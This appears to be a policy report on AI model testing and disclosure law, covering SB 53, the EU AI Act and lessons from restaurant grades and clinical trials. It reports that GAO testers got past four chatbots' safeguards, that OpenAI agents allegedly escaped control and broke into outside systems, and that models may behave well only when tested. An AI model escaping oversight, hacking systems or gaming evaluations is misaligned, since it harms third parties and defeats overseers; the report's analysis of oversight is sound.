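Government testers can use knowledge that companies and nonprofits don't have. For example, the NSA could check whether a model finds a software flaw that only the agency knows about, but it could not publish that test without revealing the flaw. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them.

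Confidentiality may also make developers and testers more candid. A developer has less to fear from handing over a model without safeguards if the results stay private, and a tester can describe a weakness in enough detail for the developer to fix it. However, OpenAI let AISI test Astra without its cyber safeguards, and AISI published an embarrassing result in September. In December, AISI published another test of OpenAI's models without safeguards. So public criticism doesn't necessarily end a developer's cooperation, although this example covers only OpenAI and a respected government institute.

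The main drawback of confidentiality is that the public must trust the agency's judgement without seeing any of it. A developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but customers learn very little from this if they don't know what the government found. The model might have done badly and the developer might have released it anyway, as a voluntary agreement allows.

Publishing only selected results can also mislead readers about the models left out. Suppose an institute tests 40 models and finds serious problems in 10. If it publishes 20 results chosen at random, each unpublished model has a 25% chance of having a serious problem. If it publishes 20 clean results and none of the bad ones, half of the unpublished models have a serious problem. Readers who assume the results were chosen at random will underestimate that risk.

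AISI's report on Astra shows that the institute publishes bad news as well as good, but outsiders still can't tell how it decides what to publish. Both institutes could publish a list of every released model they have tested, with a reason for each result they withhold, without revealing any attack methods. Customers would have good reason to ask questions about a model listed as "withheld for security reasons", though developers might object that the label would alarm them.

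An agency can also publish a finding while keeping its methods secret. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT after their release. It got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. It withheld its prompts and methods, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports.

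No developer could prevent that investigation by declining to sign an agreement. But the office tested products that millions of people were already using, so it could not warn anyone before release. It also didn't name the platforms in its detailed findings, and it agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare them. Congress could learn from the report that safeguards across the industry were weak, but customers could not use it to choose a safer product.

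### How a developer or a government can end the arrangement

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

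Anthropic says on its policy page that it submits its models to both institutes before deployment, but it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British one before deployment. It may not have had a choice. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

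The US government said it wanted to secure American systems first. That is a legitimate aim when a model can find flaws in widely used software, but British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and need the warning too. The request also gives the US testing body, which no longer publishes its results, priority over AISI, which still does. If US testing uses all the time before release, the public may lose its main source of independent government results. AISI did keep some access, since its December report covers GPT-6.2 Astra.

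Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would stop developers from opting out of American tests. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release or after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, as it could under OpenAI's blueprint.

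## Publication as a legal duty in US states and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to publish safety information since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about testing, but developers send most of the detail to a regulator instead of the public.

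SB 53 replaced a stronger proposal. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that originally provided for third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations and left out the audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch".

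The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but it wanted a legal duty because not all developers reported consistently enough. For the leading companies, the law mostly made existing practice compulsory. CSIS found the same of the other state bills that passed.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

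| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By release | The public |
| Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | By release | The public |
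| Summarise the risks of models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

A system card can satisfy the duties at release. The duties apply as soon as any third party can use the model, so they would cover a limited release like that of Claude Mythos 5.1, which went only to approved partners. They don't apply when a developer shares a model mainly for evaluation, or when only its own staff use it.

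A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A dispute like the one between Google and the Midas Project over Deep Think, which Google said ran on a model it had already evaluated, could therefore still happen under the law.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and they have to hold back a model because of a test result only if their own framework requires it.

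SB 53 adds a legal duty to follow the framework. Suppose developer A promises to run ten named biology tests before each release, and developer B promises to assess biological risk "using appropriate methods". A breaks the law if it runs only nine tests, while B could run two and probably comply. SB 53 therefore gives companies the same reason to be vague as deception law does, although a large developer can't simply promise nothing, because it has to address all ten required topics.

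Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If skipping a test saved a developer $10 million and the state caught one violation in four, fines would average at most $250,000 per violation, so a company that cared only about the fine would skip the test. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry a developer more than the fine.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is easier to apply to safety reports than the FTC's rule on deception, because the state doesn't have to show that the statement affected what customers chose. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

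The ban partly addresses the problem of unpublished failures. A large developer must summarise the results of every catastrophic risk assessment it carries out under its framework, so it can't legally omit bad ones. It could still run an informal test outside the framework and not report the result, as long as the omission didn't make the rest of the report misleading.

Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI's federal blueprint has no such requirement. However, nobody routinely compares the published and full versions under SB 53, so a developer that removed too much might never have to explain it.

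### Incidents and employees

Many serious incidents fall outside the reporting duty. A critical safety incident means one of four things: 

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

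The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in the federal bills. A model could break into another company's servers and steal its data without meeting any of these conditions. OpenAI might have had to report July's attack on Hugging Face under the fourth condition, but it could dispute whether its agents had deceived it and how much the risk had increased.

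In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for signs that they were breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

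OpenAI's request would fill a gap. The company said it had already accepted "great cost and delays" to improve its own controls. But Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young firms often could not. Limiting the monitoring duty to developers above the $500 million threshold would address much of this objection.

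The law also bars developers from punishing employees whose jobs include managing critical safety risks for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

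This might help someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who believed OpenAI had fired him for raising a safety concern. He would have to show that he had warned one of the people on the law's list and reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates on what they are doing about a report.

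### The first year

In November 2026 a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. They call the law a critical first step. They write that some of the risks it addresses went from hypothetical to documented in the year after it passed, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

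Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. Making companies disclose what they know should help legislators write better rules later, provided the information is good enough to change someone's mind. The team thinks California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

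They also leave open some basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A duty to follow a framework means little if the framework can be very short. Several contributors, who know the subject well, joined organisations with a stake in the answers after doing this work. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI.

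The public learned very little from incident reports in the first year. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state doesn't have to publish its annual summary until 2027. The summary will be anonymised and will combine incidents, so it may show how common they are but not which developer has the most. Early in 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had provided only contact details for reports, not its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

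The law faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework appeared to require. OpenAI said that it had complied with the law and that it considered the framework's wording ambiguous.

Before SB 53, OpenAI could settle that argument itself, but now the Attorney General can ask a court to decide what the framework required. The good-faith defence might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but it does not mention failing to follow a framework, which SB 53 lists as a separate violation. A developer therefore has a reason to fix ambiguous wording before a release, which it might do by clarifying the rule or by weakening it.

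### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the state Attorney General's Office, cites two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public officials to act against a public nuisance.

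The state makes several main allegations:

1. OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but tested dangerous models in an environment with known flaws and without proper monitoring.
2. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.
3. OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.
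4. Its agents attacked or entered other systems without permission, including foreign government databases that held health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
5. OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as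 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to the state's account in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the state is right, its investigators learned something important that the public had not learned from months of voluntary reports.

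Pusateri's point about other companies is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models broke into systems. That would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own controls. The third allegation might also support a case under SB 53 if the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework.

However, the state is not seeking penalties under SB 53 in either of its two claims. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws forbid. The older laws also allow court orders, which SB 53's penalty section does not mention. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful conduct. The older laws also cover ordinary hacking that falls far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

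The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each person who received a misleading assurance, a million recipients would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each company. California courts have sometimes counted this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, mostly by counting individual communications.

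California is now testing the argument that a broken safety promise can count as deception under state law. An assurance of "constant oversight" should be easier to prove true or false than a claim to have robust controls, because it is more specific. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The court would still have to decide what OpenAI promised and whether the promise covered those agents.

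California has something to lose by suing OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and budget projections suggest the money helped turn a large deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (2026). The Attorney General's decision to sue anyway is some evidence that he will enforce the law against a company the state depends on, at least after a famous incident. It is weaker evidence that he would sue over a missing test in a system card.

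### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from January 2029, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, but an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability.

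Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The new laws still allow a developer to assess its own work. If it hires an auditor, the auditor may not have a financial or other interest likely to impair its judgement, review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same work at the company in the past 12 months.

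These rules address some of the doubts about evaluators chosen by the companies, although the companies would still choose them. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up some of the deadlines by about a year and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier developers. That could eventually give evaluators in METR's position a public credential. On 18 November the state recommended further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

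Other states have adapted California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, so a large developer that operates nationally will need an auditor even though California doesn't require one. Any of these laws could lose much of its force if Congress overrides state rules.

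### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. Unlike SB 53, the Act makes testing itself a legal duty, though it does not list the tests.

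A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can comply. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs it agrees to assess a model before putting it on the European market and, in most cases, to bring in independent outside evaluators. The developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

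The justification goes into a full model report, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would make some system card results easier to interpret. For example, an official could check whether graders had counted refusals as wrong answers in OpenAI's biology tests.

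Signatories publish a summary of the report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken their safeguards. A company could therefore give the AI Office an excellent report and the public a few paragraphs. Unlike the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, the AI Office has no duty under the code to publish its opinion of each model.

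Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still obey the law, but it has to show in some other way that it complies, and it may have to answer more questions.

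Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

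Like CAISI, the AI Office has to compete with AI companies for expert staff. If the office overlooks a problem in a report that the public can't read, outside experts have no chance to catch it.

### What changes when publication becomes compulsory

The table compares voluntary publication with the two legal systems.

| | Voluntary publication | SB 53 | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the company chooses | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties for large developers | Models on the EU market, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
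| Timing | The company decides | By release | Full report to the AI Office around release; no fixed date for the public summary |
| Comparability | Different tests and scoring rules | No common tests | Recognised methods, but mostly only officials can compare the results |
| False statements | General consumer law | A specific ban | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
| Withdrawal | At any time | The duty to publish stays, but the company can change its framework | A company can leave the code but not the Act |

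The clearest improvement is in timing. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025, but in February 2026, with SB 53 in force, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card. The law may not have caused the change, because Google had already published a card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after much criticism of the earlier delay. But if the law covers a model, Google now risks a penalty for publishing its card late.

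A legal duty also improves coverage, though less than it first appears. Under SB 53, OpenAI could not exempt a model like GPT-4.1 just by saying that it isn't a frontier model, because the law defines the term. But the definition depends on the amount of computing power used in training, which developers rarely publish, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a missing report was illegal. By January 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions, taking this problem into account.

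SB 53 does little to make developers' test results comparable. If one developer counts refusals as failures and another counts them as successes, both can lawfully publish summaries that readers can't compare. The law encourages companies to match industry best practice but does not require it. A standard such as STREAM, which sets out how to report chemical and biological tests, would help more if the state made it compulsory.

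Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because companies could otherwise withdraw from their commitments. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law, Anthropic said the law would ensure that companies couldn't quietly abandon such commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. This doesn't contradict its earlier statement, because Anthropic dropped the promise openly, and the promise was in its voluntary policy rather than the legal document. But it does show that a company can still abandon a voluntary commitment under the law if it does so openly.

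The law also lets a developer change its framework before announcing the change. Suppose a model crosses a developer's threshold on Monday, the developer raises the threshold on Tuesday, and it releases the model on Wednesday. The developer has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so customers might use the model for weeks before they could read the rule it had passed. Wednesday's report would have to summarise the risk assessment truthfully, and it might be misleading if it hid the change. It would be simpler to require developers to publish any weaker rule before relying on it.

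### Does a legal duty produce lawyers' reports?

Critics of compulsory disclosure worry that companies will publish as little as the law allows, in language that lawyers have made as safe as possible. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for this. An invented report might read:

> We assessed this model for catastrophic risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside evaluator took part. We applied the safeguards described in our framework.

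The law requires only "summaries", so a developer might satisfy it by publishing a release date, the other basic details, and a summary that tells a reader almost nothing. Such a summary could leave out which tests the developer ran, how many times the model failed, and how the developer chose its thresholds.

The leading developers have not cut their reports to the legal minimum. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra eight months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic also still publishes long system cards, and says it followed the transparency practices in SB 53 before the law made them compulsory. The companies evidently have other reasons to publish, including interest from customers and researchers and concern for their own reputations.

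The legal documents give the critics more support because, as Gallagher noted, Anthropic's compliance framework is thinner than its voluntary policy. The difference matters less while the voluntary policy exists, but if competition or a change of leadership led Anthropic to drop that policy, the law would preserve only the thinner document.

California's suit could make companies more reluctant to disclose problems, because the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents the company had started to report voluntarily. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so saying less carries a legal risk too. Courts and regulators could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for problems that a company reports promptly and fixes, and reserving the largest penalties for problems it hides.

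A more detailed duty would also limit what lawyers could remove. California could require every large developer to state which tests it ran, how many attempts the model made and how many it failed, and which version it tested. Companies would lose some flexibility, and the list would need regular updates as old tests became too easy. A cautious company could still explain the results however it liked, but readers could draw their own conclusions from the numbers.

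## What happened when other industries published their test results

Economists have a well-known argument that the law shouldn't need to make companies publish their test results. If lying is illegal and readers distrust companies that stay silent, companies with good results will publish them and nearly everyone else will have to do the same. The argument depends on conditions that AI testing rarely meets.

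Other industries have tried both voluntary and compulsory publication. The table compares four cases with frontier AI.

| | Common measure | Who checks | How often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | One county-wide hygiene score | County inspectors | About twice a year | A low grade in the window |
| US clinical trials | Each trial sets its own | Anyone, using a public register | One report per trial | Little, if the sponsor fails to report |
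| Chemical companies' Responsible Care | None for results | At first, nobody outside the industry | No fixed schedule | At first, no explicit penalty |
| US bank stress tests, 2009 | The same two economic scenarios | Federal supervisors | Once, then yearly from 2011 | A deadline to raise capital, with public money in reserve |
| Frontier AI models | None | Mostly the developer, with some outsiders | Around major releases | Mostly the developer decides |

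### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

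The same reasoning works with three sellers whose products have quality 1, 2 and 3. Buyers can't see the quality, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Seller 3, who gets 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Seller 2, who gets 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In theory, only the seller with the worst product stays silent, and buyers infer this from the silence. SB 53's duty to publish would then add nothing to its ban on false statements.

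Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. Both models need several things to be true:

- Buyers can verify a claim. A diamond seller can guarantee a weight, but a doctor who claims to be the best in the world can't prove it, because nobody has defined "best".
- Disclosing costs little.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
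- Buyers can take in everything the seller tells them.
- Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing.

A fairly small cost can stop the process. If disclosing costs 0.6, seller 3 still gains by it. But seller 2 would keep only 1.4 after disclosing and can get 1.5 by staying silent alongside seller 1. An AI developer that publishes a report pays for staff time and gives up any secrets the report reveals.

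The third condition is a bigger problem for AI, because outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a test. Suppose there are 12 sellers, four each of quality 1, 2 and 3, and half of each group have never tested their products. The six untested sellers have no results to disclose, and their average quality is 2. If the two tested sellers of quality 1 also stay silent, the average quality of the silent sellers is 14/8, or 1.75. Buyers who reason correctly will then pay those two sellers 1.75 for a product worth 1.

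Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only some of the facts, and found that the salesman shows them the most favourable ones. These buyers know how many facts there are, so they can infer that the ones left out are no more favourable. Readers of a system card may not know how many tests the developer ran. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has a better than 99% chance of passing at least five, and its developer could fill a short report with those five.

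*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that sellers may also stay silent when they don't know what their audience wants. A developer might reasonably withhold a high score for finding software flaws, because it could attract a security company but alarm a regulator.

### Do readers actually distrust silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a partner or say nothing. The partner then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one.

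Players showed high numbers and hid low ones, although they would have gained nothing by hiding any number above 1 if everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes. Many partners were not sceptical enough when players stayed silent. The players who hid low numbers predicted this accurately on average, so staying silent was a sensible strategy.

Brendel, who reviewed laboratory and field studies, also concluded that an essential reason voluntary disclosure falls short is that buyers fail to see a seller's silence as bad news. Buyers make this mistake more often in complicated markets.

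The worst seller gains when some buyers mistake silence for average quality. Suppose half the buyers make this mistake and would pay 2, while the other half assume the worst and would pay 1. Seller 2 still discloses, but seller 1 now gets 1.5 on average by staying silent.

Jin and colleagues found that the problem was greatest when players did not get repeated feedback. People who read AI safety reports get almost no feedback, because they rarely learn what an unpublished test found. Professional evaluators are probably harder to fool than players in a short experiment, but few customers are professional evaluators. A standard form could help by listing the expected tests and requiring the developer to mark each one as passed, failed, withheld or not run. Readers would then see which results were missing without knowing in advance which tests to expect.

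### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed a rule requiring restaurants to display their latest hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but almost no restaurants had told customers their scores, which is hard to explain if good restaurants always gain by disclosing them. The National Restaurant Association also opposed the rule, although in theory only the worst restaurants had anything to lose.

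Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with confidential tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Their study, published in 2003, had three main findings:

1. The grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.
2. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.
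3. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

The third finding mattered because scores can rise when inspectors become more lenient. If fewer people were getting ill, the kitchens had probably become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% figure from the same years and extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer series included a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, with Los Angeles admissions peaking around 1994. Part of the later fall in admissions was due to the end of that outbreak. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found nearly the same "effect".

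The disagreement is mostly about the comparison group. Suppose admissions fall by 20% in Los Angeles and neighbouring counties, but don't change in the north of the state. Grading seems to work if you compare Los Angeles with the north, but not if you compare it with its neighbours.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but they accepted that the decline was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. The cards might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties, for example through chains, but a fading outbreak would produce the same pattern.

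Nobody has shown that the cards had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues found that even better study designs could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Publication probably gave restaurants a reason to get better grades, but we don't know whether fewer people became ill as a result.

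Despite this uncertainty, nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

The Transparency Policy Project notes that restaurant grades became inflated in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer in use. Anyone judging a disclosure law should therefore look at incidents as well as test scores, as Jin and Leslie tried to do with hospital admissions.

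The standard format is the feature most worth copying. In cities in the county that had not yet adopted the rule, restaurants could choose whether to display their cards, and hygiene improved almost as much there as where display was compulsory. This suggests that a common, official grade can achieve a lot even without a duty to show it, although the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

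Where readers see the grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another. A safety result on the page where a company buys access to a model would probably influence more customers than the same result on page 90 of a system card.

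Two differences make grades less useful for AI than for restaurants. First, Los Angeles inspectors arrive at random times, so a restaurant has to stay clean, whereas a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Second, diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Customers therefore have less reason to pay for a safer model.

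### Clinical trials and late results

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the two that went well can mislead doctors without writing anything false. A 2007 US law addresses this by requiring the sponsors of many trials to list them on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and report the results there, normally within a year of completion. Detailed rules for implementing the law took effect in January 2017.

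Registration lets anyone look up a trial, see when it ended and check whether its results have appeared. If they haven't, then in Milgrom's terms, readers can tell that the sponsor is withholding something.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked the register for 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41%) on time. The figure was 64% with late reports included, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*, so more than a third of the trials had no results on the register.

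DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any. In the earlier example of two competing companies, this is equivalent to a fine of zero.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem in Europe. Of 7,274 trials that should have posted results within 12 months of finishing, about half had done so.

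In the US study, universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule far more often than companies did, and the US government was the sponsor least likely to report results on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). Commercial secrecy therefore doesn't explain most of the violations. Many of the noncommercial sponsors may have lacked staff to do the paperwork. Frontier developers have plenty of money and lawyers, so they would probably comply more often than a university hospital.

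When many sponsors neglect to report results, readers can also infer less from a missing one. Suppose half of all trials disappoint, and sponsors fail to report 40% of the disappointing ones and 30% of the successful ones. The chance that an unreported trial disappointed is then 57%, only slightly higher than the 50% for all trials. If sponsors reported nearly every successful trial, a missing result would be strong evidence that the trial had disappointed. Enforcement therefore reduces the number of missing results and makes the remaining ones easier to interpret.

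AI developers could adopt registration before any law requires it. A developer would record each planned test, the model version and the threshold before running the test, and later publish the result or a reason for withholding it. This would go further than SB 53, which has no public register of tests. If a public entry would reveal an unannounced model, the developer could file it with an independent evaluator and publish it at release.

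A register would work less well for red-teaming, because skilled testers change their approach as they learn how a model responds. The developer could still register the number of testers, how long they would work and what they would try to make the model do.

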